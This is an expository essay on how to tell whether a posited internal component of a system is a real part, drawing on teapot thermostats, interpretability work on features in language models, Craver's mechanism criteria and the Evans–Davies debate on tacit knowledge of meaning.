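# How to test whether an internal component of a system is a real part

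## Functional parts and the structures that underlie them

Scientists explain complicated systems by dividing them into components and giving each component a job. Physiologists divide a body into organs. Psychologists divide reading into a route that sounds letters out and a route that recognises whole words. Researchers who study artificial neural networks divide a network's internal activity into patterns, such as one for bridges and another for errors in computer code. Many of these components start out as guesses from behaviour. Someone watches what the system does, supposes that it contains a unit with a certain job, and finds that this fits the behaviour. Later work sometimes finds a distinct structure that does the job. In other cases, the system does the job without having a particular structure for it.

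A small electric plate for keeping a teapot warm can control its temperature in two ways. One kind has a heating wire and a thermostat, a switch that cuts the current when the plate reaches, say, 80 degrees. The other has no switch, but its heating element is a ceramic whose electrical resistance rises steeply near 80 degrees, so the current falls and the plate settles at about that temperature. In an ordinary kitchen the two behave almost alike, and an owner who has never opened either will assume that both contain a thermostat.

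The owner's mistake about the ceramic plate matters as soon as anything unusual happens. If an ice pack is placed on the middle of the first plate, over the switch, the current stays on and the rim overheats. On the ceramic plate, each bit of ceramic limits its own heating, so the rim stays near 80 degrees. A jammed switch leaves the first plate heating without limit. The ceramic plate can't fail this way because it has no switch, and a new thermostat won't repair it. Someone who assumes a part that isn't there can make correct predictions about teapots for years and still be wrong about new inputs, damage and repair.

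The same question arises about language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported finding many patterns inside their model Claude 3 Sonnet that match human concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce the result on an openly available model, Llama 3.1. They found such patterns and could change the model's output by turning them up or down. But the effects depended heavily on where in the network they intervened, how strongly and in what context, and patterns with similar themes were hard to tell apart. If the coffee pattern in their title is the model's unit for coffee, removing it should stop the model from writing about coffee without changing what it writes about coffins. If it is a unit for something else, perhaps the letters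 that "coffee" and "coffin" share, anyone who relies on the label will mispredict how the model handles text about coffins.

### Jobs, dispositions and their bases

The word "thermostat" has a functional definition, which picks out a component by the inputs it takes and the outputs it gives. Anything that takes in a temperature and switches a current accordingly is a thermostat, whatever it is made of. A definition of this kind attributes a disposition. Max Kistler's *The Material Mind* explains dispositions through conditionals about what would happen. A vase is fragile if, in otherwise normal circumstances, it would break on falling onto a hard floor, even if it never falls. By contrast, being spherical depends only on how the points of a surface actually lie, and philosophers call such properties categorical. The categorical basis of a disposition is the underlying structure or state that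 makes the thing behave as it is disposed to.

Philosophers disagree about how a disposition relates to its basis. David Armstrong identified the two, so on his view fragility itself helps to break the vase. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson held that they are distinct and that only the basis causes anything. Kistler rejects an assumption both camps share, that only microscopic properties can be causes. All of them accept that the basis exists, which is enough for the question about parts.

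A functional part explains very little without an underlying structure. Molière mocked the idea that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". If an owner knows of a thermostat only from the steady temperature, citing the thermostat explains that temperature no better. Kistler defends dispositions by arguing that their link to their effects is not purely verbal, since a fragile vase can survive a fall onto a floor mounted on springs. That is fair, but it doesn't explain how the thing that has the disposition works.

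A real part is a component with a categorical basis distinct from those of the other components. Finding that a component has some basis is therefore not enough. The ceramic plate is disposed to stop at 80 degrees, and its structure explains why. But the same lump of ceramic is the basis of both heating and limiting, so the plate has no separate structure for limiting.

A decomposition divides a system into components and connections that together produce its behaviour. "Heater plus thermostat" and "self-limiting heater" are rival decompositions of the ceramic plate. They predict the same behaviour over the plate's canonical range, which is the set of inputs (kitchens, teapots) and outputs (steady warmth) from which the owner inferred a thermostat. The ice pack is an input outside that range, and the two decompositions predict different responses to it.

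### What researchers look for in a neural network

A neural network passes numbers through successive layers of simple units, also called neurons. A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given input. Together, a layer's activations define a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. A direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions across the units, and the point for each input lies some distance along it.

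Single units make poor candidates for parts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, report that one neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. Many researchers therefore look for features. In the commonest usage a feature is a property of the input that they take the network to represent, usually as a direction in its activations. On the strong form of this view, a layer's activation on an input x is roughly a weighted sum:

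h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is the direction for one feature, and each α is the strength of that feature in x. A layer may hold many more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

Researchers often find the directions by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many entries at once. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million entries, far too many to label by hand, so a language model labels them. It receives passages on which an entry is active and writes a description, which is scored on how well it predicts the entry's activity on other passages. Ronge and colleagues point out that such a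 label is based entirely on the inputs that activate the entry, and not on the entry's effect on the output.

Evidence about outputs comes from interventions, which are deliberate changes to an internal state. Anthropic's team set an entry labelled "transit infrastructure" to five times its highest recorded value and asked the model for the best way to a grocery store down the street. The model's answer changed from its usual "walk" to "walk across the bridge". An ablation removes part of a network, for instance by setting some activations to zero, to see what the network can no longer do. A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that researchers credit with performing one task.

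"Feature" has several meanings in current research, and disputes about whether features are real can depend on which one is used. "The model has a coffee feature" is a strong causal claim in one paper and close to trivial in another. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish two meanings that are often confused: the internal item that represents something, which philosophers call the vehicle, and the thing in the world it represents, which they call the content. A network can respond to bridges, the content, without containing any single vehicle for them. For Ronge and colleagues, a feature is an entry in a sparse autoencoder. Barez and colleagues require a geometric structure that both predicts a concept and causally affects how the concept figures in the model's behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: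 Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, call any subspace of a layer's representation a feature and leave it to experiment whether the subspace means anything. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) explains that in the theory of deep learning, features concern how the network's output responds to small changes in its weights and are defined without reference to human concepts.

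### Three claims that sound alike

Most chat models refuse some requests, such as a request for help with a weapon. Someone who credits a model with a component for refusal may mean any of these:

- The model behaves as if it had such a component. It declines harmful requests and answers harmless ones, and supposing the component predicts which is which.
- Some state of the model carries the information. From the activations alone, one can tell whether a refusal is coming.
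- A distinct structure in the model does the work of refusing.

Ordinary behaviour supports little more than the claim that a system behaves as if it had a given part. Philosophers of language have met the same problem in their debate over tacit knowledge, the knowledge that speakers use but cannot state.

Information can be easy to find in a component even if the system doesn't use it. Metal expands as it warms, so an engineer could read the temperature of either teapot plate from its width, although the width serves no function in either plate. Joshi and colleagues make this point about probes, simple classifiers that researchers train on a network's activations. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, then refusal is decodable from that layer. The layer may still not compute refusal, because earlier layers may encode some other concept that affects both the activations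 and the refusals.

Interventions test the claim about structure more directly. If researchers overwrite the activations and the model starts or stops refusing, then those activations affect refusal, at least under the conditions they tried. Joshi and colleagues still deny that this identifies *the* mechanism, because another pathway may be equally sufficient for the behaviour, and a direction that steers the model may mix several concepts. Barez and colleagues similarly conclude that although one direction steers refusal in language models, this does not show that it captures everything about how a model represents refusal.

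Papers often blur these distinctions. In a pilot study of 50 papers and 186 claims, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half the claims allow a stronger reading than the evidence supports. The count depends partly on how much causal meaning one attaches to verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers may use loosely.

### Distinct, but not in one place

A real part does not have to be in one place. Two radio broadcasts fill the same air across a city, yet an engineer can silence one and leave the other playing. Similarly, a direction in a network's activations can involve many neurons, each of which also contributes to other directions. Something in one place is also not necessarily a single component, as the ceramic shows.

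The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reviews several other marks of a part that philosophers of science have proposed. On one account, the interactions inside a part are stronger than those between parts. On another, it must be possible to change one component without disrupting how the others work. Stuart Glennan proposed a stricter condition, that one should in principle be able to take the part out and study its properties in another context. *Mechanisms in Science* suggests that this may be too strict for the short-lived parts of some biochemical mechanisms. It also allows for mechanisms whose parts are not clearly localised or spatially isolated from one another.

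The weighted sum above shows how distinctness can come in degrees. Take two features whose directions φ₁ and φ₂ have length one. Measuring the activation along φ₁ gives

φ₁·h = α₁ + α₂(φ₁·φ₂).

If the directions are perpendicular, the last term is zero and the measurement depends on the first feature alone. Otherwise, the second feature also affects the measurement. A layer with more features than dimensions cannot keep all their directions perpendicular, so some of this interference is unavoidable, although it may be slight. Two features whose directions are not perpendicular can still vary independently, but a crude intervention on one will disturb the other.

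### Real components and fictional posits

In *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), the philosopher Carl Craver argues that a good explanation of a mechanism must distinguish real components from fictional posits. His main example is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 model of the action potential, the electrical pulse by which a nerve cell signals. In their equations, the flow of sodium ions through the cell membrane depends on m³h, where m and h vary with voltage and time. They pictured three "activation" particles that must each move into position, each with probability m, and a blocking particle that must be absent, with probability h, so that m³h is the probability that sodium can pass through.

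The equations fitted the data very well, but Hodgkin and Huxley declined to treat this as evidence for the particles, since equations of a very different form would probably have fitted equally well. Craver considers the model at that stage a "how-possibly" model, a conjecture about what might produce the pulse. Later work on ion channels, the proteins through which the ions pass, provided a "how-actually" model. As late as the early 1970s, prominent scientists at the Biophysical Society's meetings were asking colleagues to declare, before using the word "channel", that it had no mechanistic implications.

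Craver lists what changed their minds as five criteria that real parts satisfy:

- Real parts have a stable cluster of properties. Researchers sequenced the channels, worked out their structure and described their responses to drugs and voltage.
- Several independent methods detect them. One can purify a channel, record from a single one, X-ray it in crystal form or see it with an electron microscope.
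- An experimenter can use them to change other things. Manipulating sodium channels alters the membrane's voltage, which opens potassium channels.
- They exist under the conditions that the explanation is about, and not only in a contrived preparation or a diseased cell.
- They are relevant to the phenomenon. The cell's DNA is as real as its channels, but it is not part of the explanation of the pulse's shape. Craver's test for relevance runs in both directions, from part to whole and from whole to part, and his book *Explaining the Brain* (2007) develops it under the name of mutual manipulability.

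He says the list is incomplete and admits that no clear threshold of evidence separates real parts from fictional ones. He also wants models to cover conditions that never occur in a healthy animal. Two models may make the same predictions about every normal pulse but differ on what happens when a poison blocks the sodium channels.

The coffee feature meets some of these standards better than others. Intervening on such features changes a model's output, but Ronge and colleagues found the effects fragile, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features sparse autoencoders extract may have no causal role.

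In Craver's own account, parts of the 1952 equations turned out to correspond imperfectly to features of the real channels, which counts against drawing too sharp a line. Craver calls this correspondence fortuitous, but the particles could also be described as a partly correct guess for which nobody yet had evidence. Colombo, Hartmann and van Iersel take a similar view of the distinction in *Models, Mechanisms, and Coherence*. For them, a how-actually model is the best-confirmed model available, as long as its support passes a certain threshold, and scientists can use it to explain without believing that it truly describes nature.

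### Parts that earn their place by prediction

Instrumentalists go further and judge a posited component by its usefulness alone. Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) defends a view close to this. He considers small pictures of 900 dots that show five black bars with varying amounts of random error. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and then listing the exceptions takes fewer, unless there are too many errors. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of it. He holds that beliefs are real in this sense, because attributing them to people lets us predict behaviour with a tiny fraction of the work of tracing every neuron.

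The process that produces a pattern need not contain anything that matches it. Dennett produced similar bars in two ways. In one, a program printed clean bars and added noise. In the other, dots clustered loosely around five centres, and a simple contrast enhancer sharpened the clusters until edges appeared. He argues that it can be rational to ignore the difference and speak of bars, even with good evidence about which process was at work. By this standard, the ceramic plate's "thermostat" is respectable too, because it is a simple summary of how the plate behaves in a kitchen.

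This view still limits what one can posit. Dennett remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns of astrology, only by selling them. But he accepts that two observers could attribute different beliefs to the same person and both predict her well over the long run, even though they disagree about particular cases and no deeper fact would settle who is right. He leaves it to others whether to call this realism or instrumentalism. He had once called himself an instrumentalist, but Stich reports in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism* that he came to regard that as "a tactical error".

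Williams and colleagues take a similarly tolerant view of neural networks. A sparse autoencoder may yield a few broad features or many narrow ones, depending on the experimenter's choices, and researchers have no principled basis for preferring one division. Williams and colleagues doubt that there must be a unique true set of features, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Many others treat the variation as a failure to find the true features.

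Prediction can require knowing about the underlying process, though. Dennett notes that his two processes leave slightly different traces. A bar that begins one dot too early is more likely to come from the contrast enhancer, so anyone who needs to predict those stray edges needs to know about the process. Joshi and colleagues raise the same objection to judging work on a model's internals only by its success on practical tests. Such success supports a wider conclusion only to the extent that it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the same test but fail elsewhere. An owner who cares only about warm tea can keep assuming there is a thermostat in the ceramic plate, but a repairer has to drop that assumption, even when judging it by prediction alone.

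## Why ordinary behaviour cannot identify the parts

You can tell the two teapot plates apart with an ice pack because they respond to it differently. But some rival decompositions predict the same response to everything, so watching for longer doesn't help. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* quotes an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who imagined two schools in Denmark. Boys at one school learn English from an old-fashioned grammar based on Latin, while boys at the other learn it from a streamlined modern grammar that allows exactly the same sentences. All the boys end up sounding alike, and both grammars fit everything they say, but each grammar guides only the boys who learned it.

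Quine was challenging the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. If speakers can't state the rules, and rival sets of rules fit equally well, it is unclear what would make one set the right one to attribute to them. The Danish boys' schooling gives only an inconclusive hint, since a fluent speaker may no longer use the rules she learned by.

### A language of a hundred sentences

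In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans reduced the problem to a language small enough to write out in full. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) describes the language while criticising Evans. It has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are a hundred sentences. If a names John, b names Harry, F means "is bald" and G means "is happy", then Fa means that John is bald and Gb means that Harry is happy.

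A theory of meaning for this language is a set of axioms from which the meaning of every sentence follows. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), an essay on the debate that Evans started, compares three of them:

- T1 has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. The axiom for Fa has no connection with the axiom for Fb.
- T2 has 21 axioms. Ten give the person each name refers to, and ten give the condition an object must meet to satisfy each predicate. The last is a rule of combination: a sentence is true if and only if the object named satisfies the predicate.
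- T3 has 20 axioms. It has no separate rule of combination, because the axiom for each predicate does that work. For any name, the sentence formed from F and that name is true if and only if the object named is bald.

Deriving the meaning of Fa takes one axiom in T1, three in T2 and two in T3. All three theories give the same meaning for Fa and for each of the other 99 sentences, so a speaker who understands the whole language fits all three. The language has no further sentences to try, so there is no equivalent of the ice pack here.

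T2 is shorter than T1, which could be a reason to prefer it, and for Dennett would make the ten names a real pattern in what the speaker does. But T2 would be just as short a summary of someone who had memorised a hundred separate meanings, so its brevity is no evidence of how she arrives at them. A better reason for rejecting lists is that real languages have no longest sentence, and a finite speaker cannot store an endless list. This argument does not decide between T2 and T3, or between Quine's two grammars.

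Jerry Fodor defended a direct inference from behaviour to inner workings. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 1968 that if a machine optimally simulates something a person can do by running through certain instructions, then the person tacitly knows those instructions, because like effects have like causes. But three machines, each programmed with a different one of the three theories of Evans's language, would all interpret its hundred sentences perfectly, so their success can't show which theory a speaker tacitly knows. If an "optimal" simulation must also match the speaker's errors and timing, fewer machines will qualify, but the inference then depends on more than the meanings of the sentences.

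Asking the speaker is unlikely to settle it either. Thomas Nagel thought people can sometimes recognise a correctly stated rule "from the inside", as a patient in psychoanalysis may come to recognise a hidden motive. Stephen Stich doubted this would work for the abstract, technical rules linguists propose. A speaker of Evans's language might readily agree that F means "is bald", but it is hard to imagine her recognising that her rule of combination is separate from her predicates.

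### One disposition, one basis

Evans thought that speakers have tacit knowledge of the axioms, which he treated as a disposition rather than a belief. He held that a belief must be "at the service of many distinct projects". Someone who believes that a soup contains cyanide may refuse it, warn her friends or serve it to her enemies, whereas a rat that has learned to avoid a food just avoids it. A state corresponding to the axiom for the name a would be more like the rat's, because it is used only to speak and understand the language.

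On his account, as Wright reports it, a speaker tacitly knows that a refers to John if she has this disposition: whenever she hears a with a predicate she tacitly understands, she judges the sentence true if and only if John has the property in question. The disposition for a predicate has the same form, with the roles of names and predicates swapped.

A speaker who has memorised the list also behaves in this way, so the conditionals alone don't separate T2 from T1. Evans therefore required the dispositions to be "full-blooded". *Interpreting Images*, a book chapter on how people understand pictures and sentences, explains that this means a single state must be part of the causal explanation of all ten judgements about sentences containing a. The disposition needs its own categorical basis. Evans counted 20 such states for T2, two of which are involved in any given sentence. T1 requires 100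 states, one for each sentence.

The two theories now predict different patterns of learning and loss. A speaker with the 20 states who has learned the words from some sentences will understand new sentences made from the same words. A speaker with a hundred separate states has to acquire each one. If injury, disease or forgetting destroys the first speaker's state for a, she loses the ability to understand any of the ten sentences containing a. If she loses the states for both a and F, she loses 19 sentences, because Fa belongs to both sets of ten. On T1, destroying one state removes only one sentence.

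A loss in this pattern would be strong evidence against a hundred states that fail independently. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten sentences from the hundred, and all ten share a word in only 20 of them. If ten of the states failed at random, they would produce such a pattern less than once in 800 billion cases. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent.

### Matching derivations with causes

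Evans's definitions are circular because he explained tacit knowledge of a name through tacit knowledge of predicates, and tacit knowledge of a predicate through tacit knowledge of names. Wright compares this to explaining a metal's ductility through further dispositions that we can describe only by assuming that things are ductile. He accepts that the circularity reflects how people ordinarily think of understanding a word, but he expects more from a description of a disposition.

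In 1987 Martin Davies avoided the circularity by stating a condition that mentions only whole sentences. According to *Interpreting Images*, the condition is that if the axioms used to derive the meanings of any sentences s₁ … sₙ also suffice to derive the meaning of any further sentence s, then the states that explain the speaker's understanding of s₁ … sₙ must jointly suffice to explain her understanding of s. This condition, the mirror constraint, requires the causes in the speaker to match the derivations in the theory. In T2, for example, the axioms used for Fa and Gb also yield Fb and Ga. If T2 is the right theory of a speaker, whatever enables her to understand "John is bald" and "Harry is happy" must also enable her to understand "Harry is bald" and "John is happy". The constraint does not require this if T1 is the right theory, because each of T1's axioms is used for only one sentence.

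Davies asked in his subtitle whether a five per cent difference can matter, referring to the one axiom that separates T2 from T3. The constraint in this form cannot detect this difference. In both theories, the axioms used for a group of sentences yield a new sentence exactly when the group contains both of its words. A learner will therefore understand the same new sentences whichever theory is true of her. Loss of understanding hardly helps to distinguish the theories either, because a speaker whose separate rule of combination failed would lose all hundred sentences, but so would a speaker with any sufficiently large injury.

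*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* reports that Davies used revision to tell them apart. Suppose people start to use a name with a predicate to mean that the person once had the property, so that Fa now means that John used to be bald. A speaker with T2 has to change only her rule of combination, and the meanings of all hundred sentences change with it. A speaker with T3 has no such rule, so she has to revise ten predicates, and she may interpret F in the new way while still interpreting G in the old. If someone is corrected only about F and immediately reinterprets every other predicate too, that is evidence for a separate rule.

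### A list that fails like a grammar

Davies also devised a counterexample to the constraint as first stated. A speaker has a hundred compartments in her brain, each holding an axiom of T1 written in an inner code, and she understands a sentence by consulting its compartment. By coincidence, the compartments form a ten-by-ten grid in which the compartments for sentences that share a name lie in the same row, and those for sentences that share a predicate lie in the same column. One kind of nutrient flows along the rows and another along the columns, and a compartment that runs short of either loses its contents.

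If the flow along the row for a stops, the speaker loses all ten sentences about John, and if the flow along the column for F stops, she loses all ten about baldness. This damage produces the pattern that Evans expected from a speaker with T2, although this speaker intuitively knows only a list. The odds against ten random failures don't matter, because the ten failures along a row have one cause.

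The grid seems to satisfy the mirror constraint as well. The open flows along the rows for a and b and along the columns for F and G are among the states that explain why the speaker understands Fa and Gb, and they also sustain the compartments for Fb and Ga. One could object that open flows are not enough, since the compartment for Fb must also have the right contents. The counterexample works only if one treats those contents as background, much as one treats oxygen as background when a match lights a fire. But that is a normal way to talk about causes, and a condition that depends on where one draws the line between causes and background is not very secure.

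The supply line for a row is a real part, distinct from the other lines, but it feeds ten compartments and carries no information about John. When ten abilities disappear together, we can reasonably infer that they depended on something in common. The pattern of loss alone doesn't support the further claim that this thing is knowledge of a name. Brains contain many shared dependencies that have nothing to do with meaning, including their blood supply.

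More precise damage could sometimes reveal that a speaker relies on a list. If an injury destroyed only the compartment for Fa, she would still understand the other 18 sentences that contain a or F. A speaker who works out each sentence's meaning from its words has no separate state for Fa to lose. Losing Fa alone would therefore count against T2, unless the speaker had also memorised some of the meanings she had worked out. The absence of such a loss would show little, because natural injuries may never be small enough to cause it.

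### Whether revision escapes the problem

Davies responded by strengthening the constraint so that a revision to the speaker's judgement about s must also explain corresponding revisions to her judgements about s₁ … sₙ. Suppose she discovers that Fa is about Jack, not John. If T2 is true of her and she traces the mistake to the name, her understanding also changes for the other nine sentences that contain a. The speaker with the grid rewrites only one compartment, so the grid fails the new test, as it should. An experimenter would have to make clear which word was at fault, though, because a correction to a single sentence could equally lead the speaker to revise the predicate.

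*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* doubts that this is enough. Revision ties causes to information more tightly than loss does, but it is still only a match between two patterns, and the essay asks why a new nutrient story couldn't fit it. One such story gives each row and column a copying device. When the speaker corrects one entry, the device makes the same substitution in the others that need it, like find-and-replace in a document. Revisions then spread as T2 predicts, even though the speaker still consults one of a hundred separate entries whenever she hears a sentence.

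Davies's defender can reply that the copying device, unlike a nutrient, has to respond to what the entries are about. That seems right, and it would be fair to credit the speaker with some structure for names. But the device works only when she updates her entries, not while she listens. Teaching someone a correction and watching it spread can therefore reveal a part she uses for learning but not for understanding. To rule this out, one would have to change the state she uses in understanding and observe the effects before she could update her entries.

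### Wright's objections and Miller's replies

Wright agreed that patterns of learning and loss would be highly significant. He even thought Evans was wrong to treat neurophysiology as the final authority, because these patterns would determine which neurophysiological theory to accept. But he denied that they would favour T2, because they fit T1 equally well if one adds a causal hypothesis, for instance that a single state is involved in understanding every sentence that contains *a*. The hypothesis is about a state and a word, not what the word refers to, so Wright saw no need for axioms about reference if the aim is to describe causes.

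The grid shows that this objection has force, since in that speaker T1 plus a shared state is true and T2 is false. Wright also suggested that a match with causal structure might show only sensitivity to the form of the words (syntax), not to their meaning. Alexander Miller (1997), in *Tacit Knowledge*, defends the mirror constraint against him. According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*, Miller replies that if a theory is acceptable only when it delivers the right meanings, it is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms mention. This is a good answer to the complaint about vocabulary, but it doesn't help decide whether a shared state carries information about John or merely maintains ten entries.

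Wright also objects that T2 has 21 axioms, but Evans assigned the speaker only 20 states. The rule of combination has no disposition of its own, although T2 would be useless without it, because Evans's disposition for F already covers what to do when F occurs with any name. That disposition is very close to the axiom for F in T3, so his account fits T3 at least as well as T2, the theory he meant it for. Davies's revision test gives the missing rule a distinct role, because a speaker who has the rule can reinterpret the whole language by changing one state.

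Wright also found the philosophers' methods odd. If the axioms are supposed to describe causal states, philosophers need data about what learners can extend to new cases, and about what they lose together, before deciding what the basic categories of words are. Philosophers had mostly taken those categories from the logician Gottlob Frege without consulting such data. Wright conceded that this might show only that Evans's account hadn't yet influenced them. Even so, the division into names and predicates is a guess about the parts, and a speaker's mind may use different categories.

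His own proposal begins with the question of how pigeons find their way home. A theorist could first use reasoning alone to write a program that turns what a pigeon can sense into a direction to fly. The theorist would then work out how a physical device could run the program, and finally discover how pigeons embody it. The states that embody the program need not correspond one to one with its axioms or be the bases of distinct dispositions.

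Miller argues that this alternative presupposes the mirror constraint. That may be so, because many programs would bring a pigeon home, and the pigeon embodies all of them unless "embody" places some condition on the causes inside the bird. Wright himself says the notion of embodying urgently needs clarifying.

His looser correspondence is still possible. *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought* links implicit rules with cases in which several dispositions share one categorical basis, and suggests that a rule might be psychologically real without being causally efficacious. Such a rule would be true of the speaker, as limiting is true of the ceramic plate, but it would not be one of her parts.

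### Tacit knowledge in neural networks

In 1990 Davies asked whether connectionist networks, the neural networks of the time, could have tacit knowledge, and concluded that they could not if their representations were distributed over many units. Céline Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that large language models can. She accepts the general shape of Davies's account, which has three requirements:

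- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs represent something.
- Causal systematicity: where several pairs of inputs and outputs share a pattern in their meaning, one "causal common factor" inside the system mediates all of them.
- Syntactic structure: the inputs with that meaning share a physical property, which brings the common factor into play.

Budding illustrates causal systematicity with a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions. A systematic network would use one process to produce "Paris" for every prompt about the Eiffel Tower. A network that had memorised each prompt separately could give the same answers through unrelated processes, just as a speaker with T1 gives the same interpretations as a speaker with T2.

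Davies thought distributed networks lack syntactic structure. Such a network represents coffee by a pattern of activation across many units. The pattern changes with context, so it may differ slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If no property is common to all the inputs about coffee, nothing ensures that the same process handles them all.

Budding considers this requirement too strict. Her weaker version requires only that inputs with similar meanings fall in nearby regions, so that the model can process them through a shared mechanism. Language models begin by turning each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that places words with similar meanings near one another. "Paris" and "Berlin" occur in similar contexts and so should have similar embeddings, but a model that answers questions about landmarks has to distinguish them. Closeness is therefore not enough, because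 it also matters whether the later layers treat nearby points as the same thing or only as similar things.

Budding acknowledges that it is hard to confirm the pathways are identical. She relies on intervention studies, chiefly one in which Meng and colleagues edited a fact in a language model's weights and found that the change mostly carried over to paraphrases and left unrelated facts alone. This is close to Davies's revision test, but it avoids the problem of the copying device because the researchers changed the weights directly and the model did no further learning before they tested it. Budding still calls the evidence preliminary. The edits were not perfectly general or specific, and a common factor may extend over several layers.

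### Systems that no input can tell apart

The gap between behaviour and parts has a simple general form in algebra. Suppose that a system turns a list of input numbers x into middle variables h = Ax and then turns those into outputs y = Bh, where A and B are matrices, or tables of fixed weights. Altogether,

y = BAx.

Now take any invertible matrix M, which mixes the middle variables in a way that one can undo. Build a second system with A′ = MA and B′ = BM⁻¹. Its output is

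B′A′x = BM⁻¹MAx = BAx,

which is the same as before for every x. But the middle variables are now Mh instead of h.

Two boxes each take in a left sound level, L, and a right sound level, R, and pass them on to two loudspeakers. The first box has a wire for each level. The second has one wire for their average, (L + R)/2, and another for half their difference, (L − R)/2, and it recovers the original levels by adding and subtracting. With L = 5 and R = 3, its wires carry 4 and 1, and the loudspeakers receive 4 + 1 = 5 and 4 − 1 = 3. The two boxes sound the same for every pair of levels, but they respond differently when a wire is cut. Cutting a wire in the first box silences one loudspeaker, while cutting the difference wire in the second leaves both loudspeakers playing at 4.

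Behaviour determines the product BA and therefore its rank, the smallest number of middle variables that could produce that behaviour. For the boxes, that number is two. Behaviour doesn't determine which two, because there are infinitely many ways to mix them. The same kind of rewriting can hide a whole component. If a system has a further step C in the middle, so that y = BCAx, one can treat C as a separate part, absorb it into A, or absorb it into B, much as T3 absorbs the rule of combination into the predicates.

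No input can distinguish systems related by M, as long as everything between x and y is linear. This is a deeper problem than two rules agreeing on the examples so far. Budding describes a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs and could be using either the ears or the pupils. In that case, a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would show which it uses.

Most neural networks are not linear throughout. Many apply a step, σ, that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so that y = Bσ(Ax). If A can produce every combination of middle values, the exchange now preserves the output for every input only when M reorders the variables, multiplies each by a positive number, or both.

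That input may lie outside the range anyone has tried. Suppose that both boxes set negative values on their wires to zero. As long as the left level is at least as high as the right, no wire carries a negative value, so the boxes still behave identically. With L = 3 and R = 5, the first box passes on 3 and 5. In the second box, half the difference is −1, which the box sets to zero, so both loudspeakers play at 4.

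## Behavioural tests with inputs outside the usual range

A listener can tell the two clipped sound boxes apart by making the right channel louder than the left. Finding such an input means working out what each decomposition predicts and looking for a case where the predictions differ. Take two systems that each receive two whole numbers from 0 to 20, x₁ and x₂. System 1 has two parts, one for each number. Each part passes on its number but never sends more than 10, and the output is the sum:

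min(x₁, 10) + min(x₂, 10),

where "min" picks the smaller of two values. System 2 has one part, which adds the numbers and limits the total to 20:

min(x₁ + x₂, 20).

When both numbers are between 0 and 10, neither limit has any effect and both systems add the numbers, so either description fits either system. But at (15, 3), System 1 gives 10 + 3 = 13 and System 2 gives 18.

An input outside the usual range can still fail to distinguish the two systems. For example, both give 20 at (15, 15). They disagree only when one number is above 10 and the other is below 10, which is true of 200 of the 441 possible pairs.

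An output of 13 at (15, 3) rules out System 2 but doesn't prove that the system being tested is System 1, because a system that limits only x₁ would also give 13. The pair (3, 15) would distinguish the two, since System 1 gives 13 and the other system gives 18. Each test rules out only the systems that would have given a different output, and nobody can list all the possible systems in advance.

Some rivals pass every test, as the memorised list did in Evans's language. Here, a lookup table with 441 entries could store System 1's output for each pair. The table may seem far-fetched, but a more ordinary device has the same advantage. It adds the two numbers, measures how far each one exceeds 10, and subtracts the excess:

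x₁ + x₂ − max(x₁ − 10, 0) − max(x₂ − 10, 0).

At (15, 3) this gives 18 − 5 − 0 = 13, and it matches System 1 on every other pair too, although it has no part that passes on a limited x₁. Behavioural tests can therefore show that the system limits each number separately, but not which parts do the limiting.

### Predicting a failure nobody expects

The pair (15, 3) is useful for comparing two rival explanations. Unusual inputs can also help test a single proposed mechanism when there is no definite alternative. The researcher works out where that mechanism should fail, then checks whether the system fails there. The teapot plate's overheated rim is a failure of this sort. Few people would expect an ice pack to make part of a hotplate hotter unless they knew about the switch in the middle. Similarly, researchers who had worked out how one network counts brackets predicted that it would fail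 on long lists.

How strongly a correctly predicted failure supports a proposed mechanism depends on how likely the failure would be if the mechanism were wrong. Suppose a researcher thinks a mechanism has a 20% chance of being right, and that a certain unusual input should cause a failure 90% of the time if it is right and 5% of the time if it is wrong. Seeing the failure multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.05 = 18, which raises the probability from 20% to about 82%. But if unusual inputs cause failures 80% of the time even when the mechanism is wrong, the same observation raises it to only about 22%. The researcher therefore needs to know how often the system fails on other unusual inputs for which the mechanism doesn't predict failure.

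A very surprising success rules out the many explanations that would have led us to expect normal behaviour, but it doesn't rule out a lookup table, which would copy the system's failures along with everything else.

### Fatiguing one channel of vision

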